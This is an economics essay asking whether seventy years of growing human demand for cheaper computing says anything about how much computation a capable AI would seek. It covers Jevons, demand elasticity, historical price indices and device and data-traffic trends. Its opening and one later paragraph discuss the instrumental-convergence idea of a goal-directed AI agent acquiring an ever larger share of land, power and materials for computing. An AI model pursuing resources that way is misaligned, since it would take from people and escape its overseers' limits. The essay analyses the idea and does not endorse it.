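# Growing Human Demand for Computing as Evidence About Machine Demand for Computation

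## The claim and the economics behind it

Computation, the operations that computers carry out, has been getting cheaper for more than seventy years, and people have kept buying more of it. Economists treat this as a question of demand, or how much more of something people buy when its price falls. In arguments about artificial intelligence, some people also read this history as evidence of what a capable machine would do if it could get computation cheaply.

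They argue that as computing got cheaper, people always used more of it. Buyers who already had far more computing power than their predecessors kept finding uses for more, and no generation of them ever had enough. More computation also seems useful for nearly any purpose, since whoever has it can search through more options and check more plans. They conclude that any capable goal-seeker, including a machine, would keep finding uses for more.

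That conclusion is one case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as money, energy or computation. Agents would pursue these things because they help with almost any goal, even if the agents do not value them for their own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument about resources in general.

The history of computing would add evidence for that argument, but the strength of that evidence depends on why demand for computing grew. Economists have debated this kind of question since the 1860s, when they asked it about coal.

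### Jevons and the coal argument

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently increases how much of it is used: "It is the very economy of its use which leads to its extensive consumption." Britain ran on steam at the time, and people worried about exhausting its mines. Jevons disagreed with writers who hoped that better engines would ease the problem. A good engine of the day got at most about a sixth of the possible work out of its coal, so better ones could in principle do the country's work with far less.

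Jevons argued that when ironmasters learn to smelt with less coal per ton of iron, their profits rise, new capital enters the trade, the price of pig iron falls and buyers want more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that the trade burns more coal in total, even though each furnace burns less for a given yield. His best example was Scotland, where ironworks cut their coal per ton of iron to less than a third of the former amount and their total coal consumption then rose tenfold. For both figures to hold, Scottish iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Cheaper iron presumably explains part of that growth, but Britain was also building its railways in those decades, and they would have needed a good deal of iron even at the old price.

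Jevons qualified his claim more than his reputation suggests. He left out household fires, which burned roughly a third of the coal, and thought that the coal families saved would mostly stay in the ground for later generations. He also allowed that greater efficiency might not increase coal use within a single trade, but argued that a growing trade stimulates all the others.

The idea returned to the news in January 2025, after the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a strong AI model that it said it had built cheaply. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posted that the "Jevons paradox" had struck again. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, a column prompted by the post, gives economists' usual explanation. Efficiency lowers the input needed for each unit of output, but cheaper output raises the number of units, so total use of the input can rise or fall. Economists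 therefore treat the Jevons effect, in which a gain in efficiency raises total use of the resource being saved, as a possible outcome and not a law. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on whether cheap AI evaluation will lead organisations to evaluate more things, warns against treating the analogy as a law. It argues that the result depends on how strongly demand responds, what the cheaper input can replace, what the other necessary inputs cost, and where the analyst draws the boundary of the activity. Jevons himself moved that boundary when he retreated from the single trade to the whole economy.

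### Elasticity and spending

The strength of the response has a standard measure. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. The simplest demand curve has the same ε at every price:

Q = A·P^(−ε)

Q is the quantity, P the price, and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as population and income. Multiplying by the price gives total spending:

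P·Q = A·P^(1−ε)

The exponent 1−ε settles what happens to spending. When ε is below one the exponent is positive, and spending shrinks along with the price. When ε is above one the exponent is negative, and spending grows as the price falls. For a tenfold fall in price the numbers are:

| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises 3.2 times | falls to about a third |
| 1 | rises 10 times | stays the same |
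| 1.5 | rises 32 times | roughly triples |

A chart of operations performed would climb in every row. Only in the bottom row did buyers put more of their money into computing.

It is hard to estimate ε from a historical chart because A changes too. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5, and growing population and incomes raise A fourfold while the price falls tenfold. Use then rises about 12.6 times and spending rises by about a quarter. Someone comparing only the first and last years would infer an elasticity of 1.1 and wrongly attribute the rise in spending to falling prices, when it came from growth in population and incomes.

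Elasticity can also change as the price falls. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, give the example of a straight demand line, Q = 1 + 3(1 − P), on which buyers take one unit at a price of one. The elasticity there is 3, so the first price cuts increase spending a lot. When the price has fallen by a third, the elasticity is down to one and spending has peaked at 1.33 times its original level. At a tenth of the original price, buyers take 3.7 times the original quantity and spend 37 percent of the original sum. If the price went to zero, they would take only four times the original quantity.

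On this line, spending saturation comes early: total spending stops rising, although use may still grow. Quantity saturation, where use stops rising even though the price keeps falling, comes only as the price approaches zero. A forecaster who measured the elasticity at the start and assumed it would stay the same would have predicted that the tenfold price fall would increase use a thousandfold.

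### Two readings of "more computation"

The claim that an agent would always want more computation could mean two things. It could mean that the agent would carry out more operations as they got cheaper. This requires only an elasticity of demand above zero, which almost every good that people buy has. Or it could mean that the agent would devote more money, matter and energy to computing as operations got cheaper, which requires an elasticity above one.

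Fears about an AI consuming resources depend on the stronger reading, that its computing would take up a growing share of land, power and materials. A machine that performs a thousand times as many operations on the same chips and electricity takes nothing more from anyone else. A record of rising operations therefore does not by itself show that the AI's share of resources would grow.

An elasticity of one is the exact threshold above which total spending rises, but only an approximate threshold for total energy use. If the price of an operation and the energy it needs both fall tenfold, total energy use rises only if operations increase more than tenfold, which requires an elasticity above one. If the price falls tenfold but the energy per operation falls only fivefold, an elasticity above about 0.7 is enough.

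Hull and Sattath's own case illustrates the threshold. They ask what would happen if Bitcoin replaced its mining calculations, which serve only to secure the currency, with calculations that somebody wants done anyway. In their model, the mining reward becomes a subsidy that lowers the price of the useful work, so total electricity use can rise even though the old mining stops. On the demand line above, if the reward equals a quarter of what buyers originally spent on the useful work, the price falls by a sixth and use rises by half. Electricity consumption then rises by 20 percent from a starting total that includes the old mining. With a straight demand line, consumption increases whenever the starting elasticity exceeds one plus the reward, measured as a fraction of that original spending. When the reward is small, this is very nearly the simple rule.

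Estimates of elasticity for computing are scarce. Hull and Sattath found none for matrix multiplication, the operation behind most AI, so they rely instead on studies of cloud computing, where customers rent machines. One study estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. A more recent one found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 across groups of rented machines, and another found about 0.5. All of these are well above zero, and they fall on both sides of one. They may understate the long-term elasticity, since a study of rental prices will probably miss applications that take years to appear.

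The literature on energy is much larger. Energy researchers study rebound, the share of an expected energy saving that is lost to extra use. Rebound above 100 percent is the Jevons effect. For a single service such as driving, the elasticity gives the rebound directly, so an elasticity of 0.5 means that half the expected saving is lost. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, reviewed the estimates they considered most reliable for petrol and household electricity and found most of them between 0.05 and 0.40. Even including effects on the wider economy, they expected total rebound to stay below 60 percent in most cases. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, is less sure. He cites two newer studies that model the whole economy and put rebound at around 100 percent, and he finds that theory alone rules out very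 little. Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, had already called the effect extremely difficult to test. A conclusive experiment would require comparing the economy with an otherwise identical one in which engines had never improved.

Blair Fix takes the boldest position, arguing in the 2024 essay *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* that efficiency gains usually end in higher consumption. Computers are a leading example. The computation obtainable from a unit of energy has risen about a trillionfold since the 1940s, and computers now use far more energy in total. Both increases are hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the growth in energy use came from efficiency, as Fix's most striking case shows. Bitcoin mining hardware became a million times more efficient between 2010 and 2024, while the network's electricity use grew about a millionfold. But miners compete for a reward,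 and in Hull and Sattath's model they spend its full value on electricity however efficient their machines are. A bitcoin sold for less than a dollar in 2010 and for tens of thousands of dollars in 2024, so spending on electricity would have soared even with the old hardware.

### What sets a buyer's elasticity

Petrol and computation may well have different elasticities, so it helps to know where an elasticity comes from. Hardly anyone wants computation for itself. Buyers want a payroll, a film or a weather forecast, and computation is one input among several. Alfred Marshall worked out rules for the demand for inputs, and John Hicks later put them into a formula, which St John (2025), in *Factor Price Elasticity of Demand*, explains for the case of labour. With every elasticity given as a positive number, it reads:

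ε = (1 − s)σ + sη

Here s is the input's share of total cost, σ measures how readily producers swap one input for another when relative prices change, and η is the elasticity of demand for the finished output.

The term (1 − s)σ is the substitution effect, in which producers use more computation in place of labour or other inputs to make the same output. The term sη is the output effect, in which cheaper computation lowers the price of the product and customers buy more of it. The cost share s multiplies η because a 10 percent cut in the price of an input that makes up half the cost of a product lowers that cost by only 5 percent.

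The rule assumes that there are two inputs and that producers minimise costs and pass their savings on to customers. It also assumes constant returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs doubles the output. Finally, it assumes that the other input is available in any quantity at an unchanged price, which is a strong assumption if that input is skilled staff.

With a cost share of 0.5 and σ = 0.8, a buyer with a fixed output target (η = 0) has an elasticity of 0.4. St John gives 0.8 as a typical figure for labour and capital, and it is only a placeholder for computation. If the buyer's customers want much more as the price falls, say η = 2, the elasticity is 1.4. The two buyers face the same prices and use the same technology, so the difference comes entirely from the demand for what they make. When computation gets cheaper, the first buyer runs more operations but spends less on them in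 total, while the second spends more.

A fixed target does not guarantee modest spending, though. With s at 0.5, the elasticity of demand for a buyer who needs no extra output would still exceed one if σ were above 2. *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, a survey by the economist Daniel Hamermesh, puts the long-run elasticity for labour, with output held constant, at only 0.15 to 0.5. Demand for software that can replace entire workers might be more elastic, and a firm replacing its staff with machines could spend more and more on computation without producing anything extra.

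Growth that comes from replacing other goods ends when there are none left to replace. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, model consumers who choose between goods made by people and goods made by AI. If the two are close substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 3, the elasticity of demand for AI goods is 2.8 when they have a tenth of the market and 1.2 when they have nine-tenths. When they have the whole market, the elasticity is one, and further price cuts don't increase revenue. This result assumes a fixed total budget, and Narayanan and Pace note that spending on AI goods could keep rising in a growing economy.

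The Hicks–Marshall rule can fail for a product whose price has fallen as far as computation's. Pemberton (1989), in *Marshall's Rules for Derived Demand*, showed that the standard rules are wrong outside special cases such as Cobb–Douglas technology, where each input keeps the same share of costs whatever its price. Chirinko and Mallick (2011), in *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand*, trace the error to Hicks's derivation, which treated cost shares as constant. The rule still works for a small price change at the current cost share, s, but a large price change alters s.

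In the earlier example, with σ held at 0.8, a tenfold fall in the price of computation reduces its share of costs from 0.50 to 0.39 and lowers the elasticity of the buyer with eager customers from 1.4 to 1.26. The elasticity reaches one after the price has fallen roughly three thousandfold, and further price falls then reduce spending on computation. Most of the product's cost by then comes from the other input, whose price has not changed, so cheaper computation barely lowers what customers pay.

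The price of computation has fallen by much more than three thousandfold. Where spending on it has kept rising, the simple example must be incomplete. Substitution may be easier than 0.8 implies, or rising incomes may have increased spending. Lower prices may also have made new applications worth running, a source of growth the rule does not cover because it takes the product as given.

Jevons recognized that more efficient engines could bring new users and uses. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anybody could afford to run it, so, Jevons wrote, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." He expected better engines to bring steam ploughs into common use and to pump sewage from towns to fields. Narayanan and Pace likewise separate existing users who consume more from new users and applications. Their example is electricity, which was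 used first for lighting. Later uses became far larger, many of them after a long delay.

Each new use of computing has a threshold price below which it becomes economically worthwhile. Total demand comes from applications whose thresholds are above the current price, and the effect of the next price cut depends on how many have thresholds just below it. Past price cuts have revealed only the applications with thresholds above the current price. Price cuts have kept revealing new applications for seventy years, which is decent inductive evidence that more remain, but only about the applications people have wanted.

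AI adds a complication because a buyer can use more computation on the same question. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) observes that each extra unit can allow a longer chain of reasoning or a deeper search. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) calls this kind of growth "architectural intensity" and distinguishes it from ordinary market expansion. An agent with one unchanging goal has no customers to please and acquires no new wants, so the output effect and most new uses, as people have known them, would not apply to it. It could still replace other inputs with computation and think longer about the same problem for as long as the answer kept improving.

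## From mainframes to personal computers, 1950s to 2000s

Between the 1940s and the 2000s, computers went from a handful of military and scientific machines to standard equipment in American offices and most American homes. Over those decades, the price of computation fell faster than the price of any other good on record. If falling prices alone can keep buyers wanting more, the effect should be easy to see in this period.

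### How far the cost fell

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) measured computing power relative to a person working with a pencil. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two of them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. A machine that does the same work a thousand times faster has a thousand units. He scored the earliest machines mainly on addition. For computers from the 1940s to the mid-1970s, he used a formula that combines calculating speed with memory and the time needed to get data in and out. He scored later machines on benchmarks, sets of test programs that by 2000 included chess, word processing and image recognition. To calculate cost, he spread each machine's price over its life, added running costs and assumed that it worked 2,000 hours a year.

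Chaining different measures over such a range could easily introduce drift. As a check, a colleague timed an ordinary Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer had 470 billion times the computing power of a person in this direct test, compared with 410 billion times on the chained index.

Progress was slow at first. The mechanical calculators of the 1930s had perhaps ten times the computing power of a skilled clerk, and in 1946 a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan in four of five contests. Progress sped up around 1945, and the cost of a computation fell by about 31 percent a year until 1980 and by about 47 percent a year after that. By 2006, after adjusting for inflation, a computation cost one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand in 1850. By comparison, electricity got only about 6 percent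 a year cheaper relative to wages in its first half-century.

Nordhaus estimates that computing power per hour worked in the United States rose from a thousandth of a unit in 1900 to about one unit by mid-century and about a trillion by 2005. Hilbert and López found in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) that the combined capacity of the world's general-purpose computers grew by 58 percent a year between 1986 and 2007, or about 15,000-fold over the period. In 2007 they could carry out 6.4 billion billion instructions a second.

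### Measuring the response to price

Computer prices and quantities mean little until they are adjusted for quality. Robert Gordon (2000), in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, used his own computers as an example. In 1983 he paid $2,500 for his first personal computer, not counting accessories. The computer he owned in 2000 cost $1,000, ran 60 times as fast and had 100 times the memory. His demand was the same in number of machines and had fallen by more than half in dollars. Under the official method, which values the new machine's features at 1983 prices, his demand was 28 times as large.

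Economists often adjust computer prices for quality with a hedonic regression, which relates the prices of many models to their features and year of sale. The quality-adjusted change is any price change that the features do not explain. Gregory Chow pioneered this work in a 1967 study of technological change and the demand for computers. According to Nordhaus, Chow judged the machines of 1955 to 1965 by their multiplication time, memory size and access time. Estimates of price declines depend heavily on the method used. *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, by Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, reports that the average price of the models on sale fell by about 11 percent a year between 1989 and 1992, but that prices fell much faster when the same models were followed from one year to the next.

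Estimates based on quality-adjusted prices put the elasticity of demand for computers above one until 2000. Gordon cites Erik Brynjolfsson's figure of 1.33 for 1970 to 1989. Gordon's later *High-Tech Innovation and Future Productivity Growth* uses the path of price and quantity to estimate elasticities of 2.03 for 1972–87, 1.33 for 1987–95 and 1.19 for 1995–2000. The figure fell to 0.28 in the technology slump of 2000–02.

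His method assumes that only price moved demand, but growth in the rest of the economy is enough to explain why the 1987–95 elasticity is 1.33 rather than about one. At that elasticity, with prices falling by about 15 percent a year, spending on computers rises by about 5 percent a year, which is roughly how fast the American economy was growing in current dollars.

Tevlin and Whelan (2000), two economists at the Federal Reserve, did allow for the growth of output. *Explaining the Investment Boom of the 1990s* related the stock of computers that American businesses owned between 1980 and 1997 to output and to the cost of capital, which combines the purchase price with interest, depreciation and tax. In the long run, a one percent fall in the cost of capital raised the stock of computers by 1.6 percent, and a one percent fall in the purchase price alone raised it by 1.83 percent. For other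 equipment, a one percent fall in the purchase price raised the stock by only 0.33 percent. Tevlin and Whelan attributed part of this difference to expectations, because a change in interest rates may soon reverse, but nobody expects computer prices to go back up.

The model also predicted investment well outside the period used to estimate it. Tevlin and Whelan re-estimated it on data up to 1989, then applied it to the actual output and prices of the 1990s. It predicted that total equipment investment would grow 6.9 percent a year from 1990 to 1997, close to the actual 7.5 percent. A model that lumped all equipment together predicted a rate about three percentage points too low.

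Tevlin and Whelan held output constant, so their estimate of 1.83 should measure the substitution effect. Computers were a small part of most firms' costs, so by the Hicks–Marshall rule a firm would have spent more on computers as they got cheaper even if it didn't want to produce more. But Tevlin and Whelan could not observe changes in production that made computers more useful, so those changes ended up in the error term. If these changes came fastest when prices fell fastest, as the spread of the web did after 1995, the estimate wrongly attributes their effect to falling prices.

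An elasticity of 1.83 is also hard to reconcile with what firms spent. By 1995 the official price of computers had fallen to just over a quarter of its 1987 level. At that elasticity, the price drop would eventually have nearly tripled computers' share of national output, but the share hardly moved.

Errors in the price index distort these estimates because statisticians calculate the quantity of computers by dividing the dollars spent by the index. If the index wrongly shows a 10 percent fall, the quantity wrongly shows a rise of about the same size, which looks like an elasticity of one. Tevlin and Whelan show that random errors of this kind pull any estimate towards one, so they think the true figure may be higher than 1.83.

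A steady error in the price index can do the opposite. When an economist compares only the first and last years, the elasticity equals one plus the growth rate of spending divided by the rate at which the price falls. An index that falls too slowly therefore makes the elasticity look further from one than it is. Gordon notes that the official index fell by about 20 percent a year between 1972 and 1987. It would have fallen by 35 percent a year if it had included the saving from the move from mainframes to personal computers, which economists had studied separately. With that correction, his elasticity estimate of 2.03 falls to about 1.6, and much of the apparent drop in elasticity after 1987 disappears.

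Neither error can move an estimate from above one to below one, or the reverse, because the number of dollars spent does not depend on the index. Combining price and quantity series that measure computation differently is riskier. By Nordhaus's measure, a dollar bought about 90 percent more computation each year after 1980, while Hilbert and López estimate that world capacity grew by 58 percent a year. Together, the two series would imply that spending on computers fell by a sixth every year, which did not happen.

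### Computing's share of spending

Spending is the best test of the stronger reading, that buyers devote more of their resources to computing as it gets cheaper, because it needs no quality adjustment. Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so the stronger reading held over the half-century. But this 23-fold rise is tiny compared with the fall in the cost of computing, which was nearly 200 billionfold between the 1940s and the early 2000s. A price elasticity of demand of about 1.1 would be enough to explain the rise. Nearly all the growth in computing power came from each dollar buying more, rather than from higher spending.

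The rise was also uneven. In Gordon's figures, investment in computers and peripherals grew quickly as a share of GDP until 1987, then levelled off at about 0.75 percent before 1995. It climbed to almost 1 percent in the boom of the late 1990s and fell back to 0.7 percent, its 1984 level, in 2001–02. The official price of computers had dropped roughly thirtyfold in the meantime.

That series excludes household purchases because national accounts treat them as consumption. The share of American households that owned a personal computer rose from 8.2 percent in 1984, according to an economics text from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, to 60 percent in 2001, according to Gordon.

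The series also leaves out software. American firms invested $143 billion in software in 1999, almost 50 percent more than in computer hardware. Information technology as a whole, including software and telecommunications equipment, accounted for a percentage point more of GDP in 2001–02 than in the mid-1980s. Programmers do not get cheaper the way chips do, so as hardware prices fall, paying programmers makes up more of the cost of a computer system.

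### Old work and new work

How long demand can keep growing depends partly on whether computers were replacing older methods or doing something new.

Scientists and the military were among the first to use computers, for calculating the paths of shells, designing atomic weapons and forecasting the weather. For the paths of shells, computers replaced people with desk calculators. Simulating bombs and the atmosphere were largely new uses, because they took so much arithmetic that hardly anyone could have done them usefully by hand.

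Almost all the computing done for payroll and bookkeeping substituted for clerical work, and machines had begun to take over that work long before the computer. Herman Hollerith's punched-card machines tabulated the 1890 census, and in 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs reported that its adding machine made a clerk six times as fast. Airlines, banks and insurers moved their record-keeping to mainframes in the 1960s and 1970s. The most visible new service for customers was the cash machine.

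Word processing replaced the typewriter. Gordon traces its improvement from the memory typewriter through slow early personal computers to Microsoft Word on Windows 98. He thinks most of the benefit came near the start, when typists no longer had to retype a page to correct it. Seeing the page on screen as it would print was a smaller gain. He saw little benefit in the latest version beyond easier training for beginners.

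Graphics were mostly a new use of computing power. According to *Computers and productivity in the information economy*, processing power in the mainframe era was too scarce to use for making machines easy to operate, so people fed in punched cards. Once power was cheap, software companies used it for windows and icons, which saved users from learning commands. Other people used it to produce medical images or play games. Nordhaus remarks that the benchmark programs of 2000 include work that the designer of a 1966 performance measure would never have imagined.

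The internet is the hardest case to classify. Gordon called much of its use substitution: people downloaded music instead of buying discs, and looked up flights online instead of in a printed timetable. But he also described checking share prices online as an old activity at a lower cost, and people usually do more of an activity when its cost falls. This output effect can continue after the old method has gone. Half of American households were online by the end of 2000, six years after the first web browsers by his count, so they evidently found the internet worth paying for.

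Nordhaus's estimates limit how much of the growth in computing power could have come from replacing human arithmetic. In the mid-twentieth century, there was one unit of computing power for each hour worked, which is as much arithmetic as the whole workforce could have done with pencils. That much arithmetic would have used only about a trillionth of the capacity of 2005. Some of the remaining capacity also replaced older tools. A word processor, for example, carries out millions of operations to do the work of a typewriter, which needed none.

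### Gordon's case that the best uses came first

In 2000, at the height of the boom, Gordon argued that computers had become cheaper so quickly that buyers had already exhausted the most valuable uses, and that the greatest benefits lay a decade or more in the past. Chips were improving exponentially, but users had no more time to use them. He could not type or think any faster on his new machine than on the one from 1983, and the extra speed saved him a few seconds when he jumped to the end of a long paper.

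He also thought rivalry explained much corporate spending. Barnes & Noble built a website because Amazon had one, and the site duplicated much of what its shops already did. Each firm had good reason to invest, even if one firm's gain was largely another's loss. Such demand has no obvious ceiling, since what a firm needs depends on what its competitors have, and it is weak evidence that more computation is useful apart from the competition.

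Diminishing returns of this sort are almost unavoidable. People buy computation until the last operation is worth only its price, so when the price falls a trillionfold, the value of the last operation falls with it. Nordhaus makes the same point. But total spending also depends on how many operations each use takes. People may spend more on computing for games than they ever did for payroll, even if each operation is worth very little, because games need so many operations. Total spending could therefore rise even if the best uses all came first.

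The flat share of GDP is better evidence for Gordon's view. He argued that even the web had not shifted demand, because price and quantity after 1995 followed much the same line as before. That could also happen if the web raised demand while the underlying elasticity was falling, and a chart of price against quantity cannot distinguish the two explanations. The slump gives some support to the second. Prices kept falling after mid-2000, but real investment in computers grew by only 4.6 percent a year, down from 33 percent in the boom.

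In the later chapter, Gordon forecast that purchases between 2002 and 2012 might grow more slowly than prices fell, steadily reducing information technology's share of GDP. Firms had built their first websites and would not need to do so again. Failed internet companies had flooded the market with used equipment. Many businesses had replaced machines early because they feared old software would fail on 1 January 2000. The share of households with a computer had stalled at 60 percent, and most of the rest said they had no compelling reason to buy one.

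### Swollen software and idle machines

Many users had bought faster machines because new software ran badly on old ones. Niklaus Wirth, the computer scientist who designed the programming language Pascal, complained in 1995 that programs were growing to use up whatever speed and memory hardware makers supplied. People at the time said, "What Intel giveth, Microsoft taketh away." By 2002 Gordon thought that even this source of demand had ended, because ordinary software no longer strained a new computer.

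Computers lose value faster than most equipment. Tevlin and Whelan calculate that average depreciation on American business equipment rose from 13 percent a year in 1989 to 16 percent in 1997, so firms had to invest more in replacements just to keep their stock of equipment the same size.

Some software bloat had a purpose. Extra computation went into menus that reduced the need for training, and into careless code that saved programmers' time. When an hour of a programmer's work costs far more than the chips, it can make sense to let the code grow, which is an example of the substitution effect. This is real demand for computation, though users may get very little from the extra operations.

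Another problem is that machines are often idle, so their capacity overstates how much computing people used. The computing figures in López and Hilbert's *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (2012) measure the maximum that installed machines could do, while their communication figures count only the information that people actually sent. Nordhaus's assumption of 2,000 hours' use a year leaves a machine unused more than three-quarters of the time, and even in those hours a computer running a word processor is mostly idle between keystrokes. The most extreme case was in telecommunications, where Gordon reports that 97 percent of fibre-optic capacity lay unused in 2002, after firms had built for internet traffic that they believed was doubling every 100 days.

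Owners of mostly idle computers still want the capacity, usually so that the computer responds quickly when they use it. This is demand for capacity, but it does not show that the owners had useful work for all those operations, and the argument about capable agents depends on useful work. The unused fibre is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that forecasts of demand were wrong.

Even so, idle time cannot account for the growth. If every computer in the world had run around the clock in 1986, the computers of 2007 could have matched their output by running for about six seconds a day. The weaker reading, that people carry out more operations as the price falls, therefore holds after any plausible correction for idle time.

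Gordon's forecast has had a mixed record. Business investment in information technology recovered in 2003, rising by about a fifth in real terms. Home computer ownership also rose above 60 percent, reaching 78 percent in 2007 according to a Google estimate cited by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. His doubts about productivity look better supported. *Progress of computing* (2023) cites research by Coyle and Mei on Britain's information and communication sector, where growth in output per worker more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–19, although it remained the fastest of any sector. Buyers can keep adding computation even as each addition brings a smaller gain. However, much of the computation they added after 2007 was in phones and data centres, while Gordon's case had rested mainly on desktop computers.

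## Devices, networks and data centres since 2010

Annual sales of personal computers and smartphones have both peaked since 2010, and mobile data traffic is growing at about a quarter of its former rate, although people who expect demand for computation to keep growing often say that nobody has ever seen it level off. Over the same period, data centres, the buildings full of servers that run online services, have taken on far more work.

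### Fewer new machines

Manufacturers shipped more than 350 million personal computers in 2011 and almost 1.5 billion smartphones in 2016, and have not matched either figure since. *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) reports shipments of 263 million computers in 2024 and 285 million in 2025, when the total was still about a fifth below the peak. Figures from IDC, the market-research firm where Ubrani and Bouchard work, also imply that manufacturers shipped roughly 1.27 billion smartphones in 2025.

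The decline is partly due to owners keeping their computers longer. Once everyone who wants a computer has one, annual shipments roughly equal the number in use divided by the years each one lasts. If a billion computers last four years, makers ship 250 million a year. If owners start keeping them for five years, makers ship 200 million, even though just as many people use a computer.

Shipments also jump when many owners replace their machines at once. Microsoft's decision to stop supporting Windows 10 did much to raise sales in 2025, and IDC's *PC Shipments Accelerate in Q3 Signaling Steady Refresh of Existing Installed Base* (2025) also cites the age of the machines in use. During the pandemic, people rushed to buy computers. Shipments then fell by 15 percent in the third quarter of 2022 as demand cooled, according to The Standard's *Cool demand hurts computer shipments*.

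Flat device sales do not mean that the quantity of computation people buy has stopped growing, because each new machine does much more than the one it replaces. APNIC's *The Jevons Paradox and Internet centrality* (2025) compares the first iPhone (2007) with the iPhone 16 (2024). The later phone has about three times the battery capacity and well over 100 times the performance. If phone sales had stayed flat over those 17 years while performance rose a hundredfold, the computing capacity sold would still have grown by about 31 percent a year.

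Manufacturers could have sold phones of constant performance at ever lower prices, but they mostly offered more capable phones. APNIC's article argues that they did so partly to make older models obsolete. The extra capacity is therefore weak evidence of how much computation phone owners had a use for, as was the idle capacity of desktop computers in the 1990s.

Device sales fell much faster in 2026, for a different reason. Smartphone shipments in the third quarter were 22 percent lower than a year earlier, the steepest drop on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Computer shipments fell by 20 percent, to 62.7 million, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026), and TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports forecasts of further decline. IDC forecasts phone shipments of 953 million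 in 2027, the fewest since 2012, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026).

The projected 14 percent fall in smartphone shipments in 2026 was not a sign of saturation either, because prices rose. Memory for phones cost about 350 percent more than a year earlier, as chipmakers gave priority to more profitable memory for AI and servers (IANS, *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026*, 2026). Data centres were in effect outbidding phone makers for the same factory capacity, so phone sales alone would suggest that demand for computation was collapsing in a year when it was unusually strong.

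Because the price rise came from the supply side, it also gives some indication of the price elasticity of demand. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) report in *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* that computer shipments fell by 4.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, on IDC's first count, while revenue rose. This implies an elasticity below one. For phones, IDC forecasts that the average price will rise by 16.5 percent in 2027 and shipments will fall by 12.6 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.9.

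These figures are rough because shipments to shops are not the same as sales to customers, and because the average price rises when makers drop their cheapest models, even if no single model costs more. They also cover only about a year, so, like the cloud estimates, they may understate the long-term elasticity.

### Slower growth in data traffic

The equipment maker Ericsson publishes the standard series on mobile data. Ericsson (2021) reported that mobile networks were carrying almost 300 times as much data as in 2011. Growth was already slowing by then. The Swiss communications regulator's page *Mobile data traffic* (2025) shows that annual growth fell from nearly 100 percent in 2018 to between 20 and 25 percent in 2024.

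The slowdown has since paused. Mobile traffic grew by 23 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Ericsson's *Mobile network traffic Q2 2026*, and the growth rate has edged up since early 2025. Wood's *The growth rate in mobile traffic has picked up* finds a similar rise in growth rates in many countries and concludes that AI is not the cause. In its June report, Ericsson (2026) still expected growth to slow to 14 percent by 2031.

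The growth rate of mobile data traffic has fallen, but traffic has not levelled off at any point in the series the way computer sales did. Mobile networks carried more than 220 exabytes (220 billion gigabytes) a month in mid-2026, about 40 exabytes more than a year earlier. That increase alone exceeded the world's monthly mobile traffic in mid-2019. Some of it probably came from traffic that moved from other networks, since 28 percent of mobile traffic at the end of 2025 was home broadband delivered by mobile signal.

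### Waking hours and eyesight

One proposed reason for slower growth is that people are running out of attention. Gordon's point that computer users have limited time was an early version of this argument. The argument fits data traffic well, because video makes up about three-quarters of mobile network traffic and people can watch only a limited amount.

Eyesight limits the detail a person can use, just as time limits the hours they can watch. Normal eyesight can separate two points about a sixtieth of a degree apart, which is equivalent to about 290 dots per inch on a phone held 30 centimetres from the eye. Good phones passed that density around 2010. Sending a sharper picture to the same screen uses more data, but most viewers cannot see the difference. If both viewing hours and visible detail have a maximum, so does the amount of video data one person can use.

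That maximum is well above what phones now receive over mobile networks. Ericsson put the average at 22 gigabytes a month per active smartphone at the end of 2025. If a good high-definition stream uses 5 megabits a second, or 2.25 gigabytes an hour, the average phone receives enough data for about ten hours of video a month. Someone who watched during all 480 waking hours in a month would need 1,080 gigabytes, nearly 50 times as much. At the 12 percent annual growth Ericsson forecasts, the average would take 34 years to reach that amount.

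People are closer to the limit of their viewing time than mobile traffic alone suggests, because they also watch a great deal over Wi-Fi and on televisions, and nobody will spend every waking hour on video. Limited attention may well be slowing the growth of total viewing. But it cannot be the main reason that mobile traffic slowed, because viewers could raise that traffic without watching more, by switching off their Wi-Fi.

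The average phone in Ericsson's India region uses 37 gigabytes a month, against 5 in sub-Saharan Africa. Differences in waking hours cannot explain a gap this large. Prices, incomes and the lack of fixed broadband are likelier explanations. Ericsson forecasts the slowest growth for the Gulf states and India, where use is already highest, which is consistent with use approaching a limit. But it forecasts the fastest growth, 15 percent a year, for regions that include Western Europe, where use is already above the world average.

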